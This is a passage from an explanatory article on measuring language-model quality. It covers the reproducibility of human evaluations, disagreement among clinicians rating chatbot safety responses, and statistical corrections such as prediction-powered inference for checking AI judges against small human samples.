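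Removing votes to see whether the ranking changes is most useful for judging errors that a confidence interval ignores, since the interval assumes that votes are honest and represent the intended population. If a developer suspects that 1% of votes come from bots or careless clicks, and removing 0.1% could reverse the ranking, the developer can't rely on it. The influential votes are also worth reading, but deleting them because they look odd would bias the result, since even the best model sometimes gives the worse answer.

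Counting how many votes must be removed to change the result reveals very little about the reliability of a small evaluation. If 15 of 25 people prefer the new model, removing five of their votes, or 20% of the total, produces a tie. That looks far more robust than Chatbot Arena's rankings, but a split at least this uneven would occur 42% of the time if people had no preference on average. Whether new raters would agree is a separate question, most directly answered by running the study again.

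### Repeating whole studies

ReproHum, a project in which laboratories around the world rerun published human evaluations of language systems, struggled to find studies it could repeat. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report that only 13% of the papers they considered had enough obtainable information and few enough practical barriers for a rerun. All but one of the experiments they then selected turned out to have flaws that made a rerun questionable. The project therefore changed its plan and standardised each experiment before having two laboratories repeat it.

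Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, present 14 reruns of nine experiments by the project's partners. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the rerun put the two in the same order as the original:

| What people judged | Format | First rerun | Second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of generated text | Choice between two, or tie | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
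| Meaning preserved in paraphrases | Choice between two | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | Ranking of three | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Ease of understanding medical texts | Ranking of four | 6 of 6 | – |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | Score from 1 to 5 | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | Score from 1 to 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Clarity of text generated from data | Score from 1 to 7 | 12 of 15 | – |
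| Repetitions in text generated from data | Count | 11 of 15 | – |
| Social acceptability of statements | Yes or no | 2 of 3 | – |

In total, 87 of the 113 orderings (77%) matched, compared with about half expected by chance. Six of the 14 reruns matched the original on every pair. Orderings from experiments that used comparisons or rankings matched about as often (26 of 32) as those from the other experiments (61 of 81). Since these studies were among the few that anyone could repeat, the figures may well overstate reliability in the field as a whole.

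Belz and Thomson noticed that experiments with more raters and simpler questions tended to be more reproducible. Nine experiments are too few to be confident about either pattern, and the fluency comparison was an exception to both.

Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, ran one of the two fluency reruns and could not reproduce the original results. Their participants picked a winner more often. When the original raters compared a system called DExperts with GPT-2, they chose a tie 40% of the time, compared with 23% and 32% in the two reruns. A tie was the most common answer in the original but not in either rerun, and Belz and Thomson counted the finding as unconfirmed. Yet all three studies found essentially the same preference between the two systems, with wins for DExperts exceeding losses by 0, 1 and 2 percentage points.

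### One experiment, two verdicts

The two reruns of the fact-checking experiment reached opposite conclusions. The original, *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), compared three explanations of why a claim was true or false. A human wrote one, an AI model trained only to explain wrote another, and a model trained to explain and check the claim at the same time wrote the third. Three raters ranked the explanations for 40 claims by coverage, meaning whether they included all the important points.

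Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, recruited three PhD students to rank explanations of the same 40 claims, and their results supported the original. Gao, Ruan and Wan (2024), in their own *ReproHum #0087-01* report, found drastically different ranks and could not confirm one of the paper's important conclusions. These are the average ranks, where lower is better:

| | Human-written | AI, explanation only | AI, joint training |
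|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Loakman and Lin | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| Gao and colleagues | 2.18 | 1.93 | 1.62 |

The human explanations ranked first in two studies and last in the third. Gao and colleagues suggest that their raters may have understood coverage differently. Both reruns reported higher agreement than the original, so poor agreement within the panel does not explain the change. Raters on one panel can agree with each other and still interpret coverage differently from those on another.

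Such a reversal could easily occur with only three raters per study. Loakman and Lin's three raters placed the human explanations 0.65 ranks ahead of the jointly trained model's, 0.13 behind and 0.20 ahead. These values give a 95% interval of about −0.7 to 1.2 for the average across raters in general, which includes Gao and colleagues' result of −0.56. Neither panel was large enough to establish which explanations rank higher, so the two laboratories' results don't clearly conflict.

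The comparison between the two AI models was more consistent across studies. The jointly trained model was ahead by about 0.2 to 0.3 ranks in all three. All six raters across the original study and Loakman and Lin's rerun also ranked it higher on average. If raters were equally likely to lean either way, all six would favour the same model only 3% of the time. This result supports generalising to other raters, but not to other claims that need checking, because Loakman and Lin deliberately reused the original material.

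### Rankings and effect sizes

A rerun can keep the ranking and still change the practical conclusion. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated an evaluation of a tool that highlights possible errors in machine translations. They used the same translations, interface and instructions as the original, with two new raters. In both studies, the tool was better at detecting omissions than additions:

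| Share of highlighted text that was a real error | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 36.3% | 14.2% |
| Additions | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Difference | 34.0 points | 12.3 points |

The ranking is the same, but the difference shrank by almost two-thirds. For someone deciding whether to check the tool's warnings about omissions, one real error in three is very different from one in seven. Most of the drop came from the panels' disagreement over whether leaving out something trivial or easy to infer counts as an error. The original raters marked 107 passages as errors for this reason, while the new raters marked only 7.

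If two systems are equally good, a rerun still has a 50% chance of repeating their ranking. In the invented study with 20 prompts and three raters, where the standard error was 0.26, a true gain of 0.4 points would raise that chance to 88%. A matching ranking is therefore less than twice as likely with a gain of that size as with no gain.

The size of the second estimate is much more informative than whether the ranking repeats. Suppose the first study found a gain of 0.4 points and a rerun with new prompts and raters finds 0.4 again. Averaging the two gives a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.77, so the improvement is now significant. If the rerun instead finds a gain of 0.05, the ranking is the same, but the average falls to about 0.23 and the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.59, which includes zero.

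Counting rankings can also make a study look less reproducible than it is. In the original social acceptability experiment, two systems both scored 74.66%. Their scores differed by three points in the rerun, which counted as a failure to confirm the finding, although a gap that small could easily arise by chance.

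## Reliability found in expert safety ratings

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that mental health experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Developers turn to clinicians for ratings like these because most people don't know what a chatbot should say to someone who is suicidal or delusional. But clinicians often disagree about this. In recent studies, the reliability of a single expert's ratings ranges from below 0.1 to almost 0.8.

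### OpenAI's sensitive-conversation evaluation

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. Undesired responses fell by 39% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms (n = 677), by 52% for self-harm and suicide (n = 630), and by 42% for emotional reliance on the chatbot (n = 507). The three samples total 1,814, so n probably counts responses.

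OpenAI gives no confidence intervals. It does not say how many clinicians scored each response, whether they knew which model had written it, or whether the same clinicians scored both models. It also leaves out the undesired rates themselves, and a 39% reduction is much more certain if the starting rate was high. The intervals below assume that the 677 responses were independent and split evenly between the two models:

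| Undesired rate, GPT-4o | Undesired rate, new GPT-5 | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.5% | 26% to 50% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 13% to 57% |
| 10% | 6.1% | −3% to 64% |

The true rates are probably nearer the top of the table, because OpenAI used conversations it considered challenging. If so, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance in which responses the clinicians saw.

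The intervals do not allow for differences between clinicians. If the drop that each clinician would find varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, this variation alone would give the average drop a standard error of 8.7 points with three clinicians and 2.1 points with 50. The panel may have been unusually large, since more than 170 clinicians contributed to the project, but that total includes people who only wrote model answers or gave general advice. If some of the raters had also written model answers for training, they would have been looking for the behaviour that the new model had learned from them, much like the raters in the audiologist study.

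### What 74% agreement means

The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. The corresponding kappa depends on how common undesired responses were. For agreement of 74%, the middle of the range, it would be:

| Responses each clinician calls undesired | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
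| 30% | 58% | 0.38 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 74.5% | −0.02 |

If the undesired rate were 50%, the clinicians would be about as consistent as the people who compared responses for InstructGPT, but if it were 15%, they would be no more consistent than people assigning labels at random. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth without the actual rates.

Even a low kappa would not by itself make the improvement doubtful, because random errors usually make a difference look smaller. If each clinician mislabeled 15% of responses, whichever model wrote them, two clinicians would agree about 74% of the time. A true fall from 36% to 13% (a 64% reduction) would then appear as a fall from 40% to 24% (a 40% reduction).

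Errors that favour one model are more worrying, and 77% agreement would not rule out a bias that all the clinicians shared.

### Expert, automated and production results

OpenAI published two other kinds of evidence with the expert ratings. Automated graders scored more than 1,000 conversations in each area, and OpenAI estimated how often responses fell short in real use. The automated column below is calculated from the compliance rates that OpenAI reports:

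| Area | Experts: reduction from GPT-4o | Automated: reduction from August GPT-5 | Real use: reduction from August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 94% | About 80% |

All nine figures show an improvement, but the baselines differ. The experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The expert ratings therefore can't separate the gains from the October update from those GPT-5 had already made at launch.

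The different baselines probably don't explain the whole gap between the expert and automated results. On psychosis and mania, automated grading marked 8% of the new model's responses as falling short, compared with 73% for the August GPT-5. If the experts had applied the same standard to the same conversations, a 39% reduction to 8% would mean that GPT-4o had failed only 13% of the time, making it far safer than the August model that replaced it. The same calculation for emotional reliance gives 5% for GPT-4o and 50% for the August GPT-5. It seems more likely that the experts saw different conversations or were stricter.

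The choice of test cases may also have inflated the automated results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance were built around cases that existing models handled badly. Testing on an old model's failures favours the new model. The failure rate fell by 90% and 95% on these two tests, but by only 44% and 47% on two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had. However, the update targeted mental health and emotional reliance, so some of the larger improvement is presumably real.

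The estimates from real use avoid this selection, but they depend on software to find very rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change such figures. The self-harm estimate also reflects other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the time.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

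In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) give the details that OpenAI left out. They wrote prompts about ten kinds of risk, from suicidal thoughts to shaming people for symptoms of ADHD, and collected 90 responses from each of four AI models. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each one.

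The single-rater ICC was low for every quality. The last column uses the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate how many such psychiatrists it would take to reach a reliability of 0.8:

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
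| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| All eight pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |

The pooled figure is higher than the ICCs of six of the eight qualities, whose average is 0.21. This is probably because the pooled figure also counts the psychiatrists' agreement that the responses did better on some qualities than on others. Eleven psychiatrists is therefore an optimistic estimate for most individual qualities.

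The psychiatrists disagreed most on topics where a bad response could do the most damage. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by how far scores lay from the three psychiatrists' average. This distance was 0.60 points for hallucinations and for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Suicidal thoughts and ADHD differed by 0.14 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26). That interval is probably too favourable, because the comparison is between one of the highest categories and the lowest, and each category has only about 36 responses. Still, the four topics with the most disagreement were all related to psychosis, suicide or self-harm.

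The low ICCs for harm may partly reflect how few dangerous responses there were. On both harm scales, where 5 means no foreseeable harm, the psychiatrists' averages ranged from 3.9 to 4.8. Raters have difficulty distinguishing responses reliably when nearly all are fairly safe.

### Disagreements of principle

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of AI. Rater A's average was 3.8 and Rater C's was 2.1. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

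Interviews after the ratings explained why the raters disagreed. Rater C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, whereas Rater A was satisfied if a response recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues trace these differences to three clinical frameworks. Rater A put avoiding harm first, Rater B cared most about whether a person would seek help, and Rater C emphasised cultural context.

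Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. A simpler explanation is that Rater C scored nearly everything lower than the others did. Alpha is negative when scores for the same response differ more than scores drawn at random. This happens when raters differ greatly in severity, because two scores for the same response always come from different people, while two scores drawn at random sometimes come from the same person. The positive ICC shows that the psychiatrists agreed slightly on how the responses ranked.

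Much of this disagreement would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, because Rater C would give most responses from both versions a 2. But if the new version added a reminder that it was an AI, Rater C's scores might rise from 2 to 4 while Rater A's stayed at 4, and the average gain would then depend on how many people on the panel shared Rater C's view.

Adding more raters does not settle a disagreement like this. A reliability of 0.8 means that another panel of 11 from the same population would give the responses similar scores. If half of psychiatrists would give a response a 4 and half would give it a 2, a large enough panel will reliably average 3. Under the study's rubric, a 3 describes a response with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, and neither group thinks that description fits. A panel from a hospital where most psychiatrists insist on disclaimers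 would reliably give a different average. It is up to the developer to decide whether to require a reminder, and raters can then be asked whether a response includes it.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, since the psychiatrists understood the task and held different views. Their evidence is strongest on boundaries, but even there the rubric caused some of the disagreement. The rubric assigned a 2 to responses that had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 to responses that clearly stated the AI's role and recommended professional care where appropriate. Many responses probably recommended professional care without stating the AI's role, and the rubric gives no rule for scoring them.

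The explanation for Rater C's harm scores is less convincing. They were the highest of the three, and Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that Rater C saw more danger, but high scores in the rubric mean less harm. Either Rater C considered the responses safer than the other raters did, which doesn't fit the account of a consistently demanding rater, or used the scale backwards, which would be a measurement error. The psychiatrists scored each response only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from lapses by the raters.

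### A clear difference despite low reliability

A study of diabetes advice found reliability close to the psychiatrists' pooled figure. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked six senior British diabetes clinicians to answer 144 questions about patients' glucose readings. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Three of the clinicians then scored each answer on six qualities, and none rated their own answers. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.272 for one clinician and 0.529 for the average of three. For clinical accuracy, these figures were only 0.087 and 0.223.

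The chatbot nevertheless scored 0.78 points higher on average, with a published 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.87. As in the audiologist study, ratings could still show a clear difference between two sources even when raters agreed poorly about individual answers.

The published interval is too narrow for a claim about diabetes clinicians in general. The statistical model allowed some raters to be stricter than others, but assumed they all favoured the chatbot by the same amount. If the diabetes raters' preferences varied as much as those of the four audiologists (a standard deviation of 0.71 points), the interval would run from about 0.04 to 1.53. The human answers also came from a small sample of six clinicians. One averaged 40 words per answer and another 191, compared with 211 for the chatbot.

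Guo and colleagues also asked the raters to guess who had written each answer, which the chemistry and audiologist studies did not do. The raters identified the source correctly in 81% of all cases, and in 88% of the cases where they made a guess. Removing the names therefore did little to hide the source. Clinicians who knew GPT-4o's style might also have recognised its responses in OpenAI's evaluation, even if OpenAI concealed the models' names.

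The study also shows how strongly an ICC depends on the range of responses. The ICC was 0.272 across all answers, but only 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians'. Much of the overall figure therefore came from agreement that the chatbot's answers were better. Two versions of one chatbot usually differ much less than a chatbot and a busy clinician, so the same raters would probably have a lower ICC in a before-and-after study.

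### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has far more raters. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of 34 criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, response and criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two physicians. The physicians considered the criterion met in 77% of judgments and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

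Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the verdicts into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for a small share of the variation in ratings, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

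The residual in Borgohain and Mariathas's model contains real differences between responses as well as noise in physicians' judgments of particular cases, though they treat it all as noise. The model has no term for the case, so if both physicians say that a poor response fails a criterion, their agreement is counted in the residual.

The disagreement rate roughly indicates the size of each part. With 77% of verdicts positive, two unrelated verdicts would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. The physicians differed 22.5% of the time, or 64% as often, so about 64% of the variance is disagreement and 36% is shared. The criterion accounts for 16 points of the shared variance, which leaves about 21 for differences between cases that the physicians agree on. The residual therefore consists of about 21 points of agreement and 61 of disagreement. One physician's verdict has a reliability of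 about 0.36, even though two physicians agree more than 77% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that predicted which cases physicians disagreed on. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. None of the 300 comparisons between medical specialties was significant after correction for multiple testing. A model based on simple features such as length and wording predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and one based on the meaning of the text did no better.

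Missing information was one of the few useful predictors. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians agreed just as often when medicine had no settled answer as when there was no uncertainty. They disagreed roughly twice as often when the conversation left out something they needed to know. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study described the same difficulty, saying that raters have to imagine the person who receives the response and may each imagine someone different. Adding details such as age and medical history to the prompts might therefore reduce disagreement, although nobody tested this by adding them. But users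 often leave such details out, so more complete prompts would be less realistic.

Even this distinction explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged a case twice, so the effect of this inconsistency can't be measured. The analysis also did not estimate whether some physicians favour particular AI models, which is the disagreement that matters most when comparing models.

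### Trained clinicians with a structured rubric

Clinicians agreed much more closely in a test called VERA-MH, which assesses how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues generated 90 conversations between simulated users and three chatbots. Six clinicians rated the conversations, with three rating each one, and did not know which chatbot had produced it. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

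The clinicians filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had named a 24-hour crisis service, rather than giving an overall impression. Their answers determined a rating on each of five dimensions, from best practice to high potential for harm, or "not relevant" if the user showed no sign of risk. Krippendorff's alpha across all five dimensions was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82).

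Clinicians disagreed in 229 of the 1,350 pairs of ratings, and in 63 of those one chose best practice while the other chose high potential for harm. The most serious failure determines the rating for a dimension, so a different answer to a single item can move a conversation's rating from one end of the scale to the other.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial of the same test, in which 15 clinicians with little training used an older rubric and gave the same rating only 43% of the time. They rated 46% of chatbot behaviour as best practice and 7% as actively damaging. If almost all the other ratings fell into one category, the clinicians would agree about 44% of the time by chance.

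| Ratings | Experts | Format | Reliability of one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH, first trial | 15 clinicians | Five broad dimensions | Near zero |
| Mental health responses | 3 psychiatrists | Eight 5-point scales | ICC 0.27, alpha 0.15 |
| Diabetes answers | 6 diabetes clinicians | Six 5-point scales | ICC 0.27 |
| HealthBench | 186 physicians | Criterion met or not | About 0.36 |
| VERA-MH, later study | 6 clinicians from one company | 30 specific items | Alpha 0.77 |

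### What explains the gap

The choice of coefficient does not explain why reliability was so much higher in VERA-MH. Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for their pooled ratings, and it was only 0.15, so the gap between the two studies is even wider when they are compared on the same coefficient.

A greater range of responses probably explains part of the higher reliability. Some of the simulated users were in immediate danger and others were not at risk at all, and the clinicians used all four ratings often. Pooling the dimensions also raises reliability. The clinicians saw a high potential for harm in 54% of ratings of whether the chatbot asked about the user's safety, but in less than 1% of ratings of its supportiveness, so they would have agreed fairly often just by knowing the usual result for each dimension. But a greater range alone is unlikely to be enough,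 because the variance between responses would have to be about nine times as large to raise reliability from 0.27 to 0.77 without reducing the raters' errors.

Training and a shared workplace may explain more of the agreement. Bentley and colleagues gave the clinicians feedback after every 30 conversations, but alpha was already 0.81 in the first 30, so the feedback can't have caused the high agreement. The initial training could have, as could the company's habits and policies on managing risk. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that agreement might be lower among clinicians from elsewhere.

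The rubric is also a likely cause. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, credit its sequence of narrow questions with making clinicians more consistent. The two VERA-MH trials also differed in their raters, training and conversations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the rubric's effect. Physicians in HealthBench also answered yes-or-no questions about specific criteria but agreed only moderately, so the format alone doesn't ensure high agreement.

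The VERA-MH rubric does settle some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. A chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI can't receive the top rating for boundaries. Rater A would have had to mark such a response down, whatever their own view, and would then have agreed with Rater C. This makes the ratings more reliable, but it doesn't show that the reminder makes anyone safer. An alignment change that added the reminder to every response would raise a model's score even if users ignored the reminder.

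## Using a small human sample to check an AI judge

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers use a language model, called an AI judge, to score thousands of responses in place of human raters. They then have people rate a small subset of those responses, and they report how closely the judge's scores match the human ratings. If agreement is high, they treat all the judge's scores as if people had given them.

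An agreement rate measured on a small subset is uncertain. If a judge and a person give the same verdict on 27 of 30 responses, the 95% interval for their true agreement runs from about 74% to 98%. *Metric Match* draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. This reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with using a single random subset. But even an exact agreement rate would not show that a comparison between two versions is right.

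### Why high agreement is not enough

An AI judge can agree with people on 95% of each version's responses and still report an improvement of 10 percentage points between two equally safe versions. This happens if all its mistakes on the old version are safe responses that it calls unsafe, and all its mistakes on the new version are unsafe responses that it calls safe. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves the general rule that an agreement rate of *r* guarantees the judge will rank two versions correctly only when the true difference between them is more than 2(1 − *r*).

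A judge's errors can easily differ between versions of a model, because an alignment change often alters features that judges react to. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three known influences on judges: a response's position, its length and the family of the model that wrote it. A judge that favours long answers would overrate a version trained to explain its refusals.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison in which an AI judge ranked two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, both small models, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5,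 scoring 0.09 and 0.38 respectively on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the result worse, leaving Gemma 3 behind by 33 points. Estimating the correction separately from each model's own answers correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. A developer who validated a judge on one version of a model therefore can't assume that the judge's errors will be the same on the next version.

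If the error rates are the same for both versions, the judge correctly shows which version fails less often but misstates the size of the difference. For example, a judge that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones shrinks every difference in failure rates by 15%. It also overstates the failure rate itself whenever the true rate is below one third, according to a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

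### Correcting the judge's scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human ratings to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. For a before-and-after comparison, it works as follows:

1. The judge scores both versions' responses to all *N* prompts. Average its new-minus-old differences, *J*.
2. Choose *n* of the prompts at random and have people score both versions' responses to them.
3. For each of these prompts, subtract the judge's difference from the human difference, *H*, and average the results.
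4. Add the two averages.

Corrected gain = mean of *J* over *N* prompts + mean of (*H* − *J*) over *n* prompts

Its variance is approximately

Var(corrected gain) = Var(*J*)/*N* + Var(*H* − *J*)/*n*

This treats the two sets of prompts as separate samples, which makes little difference when *N* is much larger than *n*. The corrected gain is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, but only if the human-rated prompts are a random sample, which a subset chosen by Metric Match is not.

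A poor judge can make the corrected estimate noisier than the human ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

Corrected gain = mean of *H* over *n* prompts + λ × (mean of *J* over *N* prompts − mean of *J* over *n* prompts)

With λ = 1 this is the same as the first formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If ρ is the correlation between the human and judge differences, the best weight makes the *n* human ratings as informative as

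n_eff = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

ratings without a judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using this formula to decide whether a judge is worth the trouble.

### When the judge saves human ratings

In this invented example, an AI judge scores responses from two versions of a model to 5,000 prompts, and its scores show a gain of 0.50 points. People rate the responses to 100 of those prompts, with a different rater for each prompt, and their ratings show a gain of 0.35. The judge's scores on the same 100 prompts show a gain of 0.55, which overstates the gain by 0.20. Subtracting this error from the judge's result on all 5,000 prompts gives a corrected gain of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

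With the variance components used throughout, one rater's difference has a variance of 1.5, of which 0.40 is variation between prompts that is shared by all raters and 1.10 comes from the individual rater and rating. In the best case, the judge predicts the shared part exactly, apart from a constant bias. Var(*J*) is then 0.40 and Var(*H* − *J*) is 1.10, so the standard error is √(0.40/5,000 + 1.10/100) = 0.105, compared with 0.122 without the judge.

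The second column below keeps the total at 1.5 but assumes that raters agree much more:

| | Raters often disagree | Raters mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Variance shared by all raters | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Variance from individual raters and ratings | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Standard error, 100 human ratings only | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Standard error, corrected judge | 0.105 | 0.057 |
| The 100 human ratings are worth | 135 | 463 |
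| Human ratings needed to detect a gain of 0.3 with 90% power | 130 instead of 175 | 36 instead of 175 |

The judge greatly reduces the number of human ratings needed when people mostly agree and the main uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. When people disagree, noise in their ratings limits how precisely the study can measure the judge's bias. Even unlimited judge scores would leave the standard error in the first column at 0.105. The judge's uncorrected scores would give a narrow interval, from 0.48 to 0.52, that excludes the corrected gain.

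Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, but a low ρ² can reflect noisy human ratings as well as a bad judge. In the first column, ρ² is 0.27 even though no judge could do better. Averaging two raters per prompt would raise it to 0.42, but the same 100 ratings would then cover only 50 prompts, and the standard error would still be 0.105.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In a safety test, this limit applies if the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model fails. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags safe responses to another 2% of prompts. The judge is right 98% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.49, so the judge can't quite double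 the effective size of the human sample. Without the weight λ, the judge would add nothing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of *H* − *J* for yes-or-no verdicts as the judge's error rate minus the square of its bias. Here that is 0.0196, the same as the variance of the human verdicts.

### Shared raters and related prompts

The example gave every prompt a new rater. If three people share the 100 prompts instead, their different views of the new version no longer average out over 100 raters, and the variance becomes

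0.40/5,000 + 1.00/100 + 0.10/3 = 0.043

The standard error doubles to 0.21. More judge scores and more prompts could not bring it below 0.18, the same limit as with three raters and no judge. The correction makes the judge's scores match those of the people who rated the subset, so the corrected scores also reflect those raters' peculiarities.

Related prompts cause a similar problem. If the judge misjudges one response to a template, it will probably misjudge others, so its errors within a template are not independent. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, add up the errors within each cluster and calculate the variance from those totals. They tested this on television news data in which software identified the politicians on screen. The standard 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value less than 60% of the time, while the clustered intervals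 could reach 95%.

Their method also works when people have rated only some of the responses in a cluster. Spreading human ratings thinly over many templates is usually better than rating every response to a few. But the theory relies on many independent clusters, so it doesn't hold for a study with eight templates or three raters. It also doesn't cover designs where the same raters work across several templates, because those templates are then no longer independent.

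### Simulations with small human samples

Arawjo built these corrections into nine common statistical tests in evalstats, a free software package for small AI evaluations. To check them, Arawjo simulated biased judges in 2,046 scenarios per test, all with no true difference between conditions. The corrected tests kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%, while tests on the judges' raw scores often far exceeded it.

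On 1-to-5 scales, the raw scores produced the most false positives when agreement, measured by weighted kappa or the ICC, was between 0.80 and 0.90. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. In these simulations, better agreement often meant less random error, which makes any remaining bias towards one condition easier to mistake for a real difference. The exact rates depend on the biases that Arawjo chose to simulate. Unbiased judges had the correct false-positive rate at every level of agreement.

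Arawjo also gives an example with real data from 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. Trained raters scored every essay and found no significant difference between topics (P = 0.47). The average score from six AI judges agreed well with the human scores on a sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66), but the judges' raw scores showed a significant difference between topics (P = 0.0002). After correction, the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of the human-rated essays, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

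evalstats refuses to correct a judge with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. These minimums keep the calculation from breaking down, but they don't make a study large enough for its purpose. With 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, 30 human ratings are worth 47. If a paired difference has a variance of 1.5, that is enough to detect only gains of about 0.58 points with 90% power. The package also has no formal method for several raters who disagree, so its intervals leave out the extra uncertainty from using the same three people throughout.

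### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a judge to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. From the human-rated subset, they estimate how often the judge flags unsafe responses (*t*) and safe ones (*f*). A model exactly at the limit would have this share of its responses flagged:

α′ = f + (t − f)α

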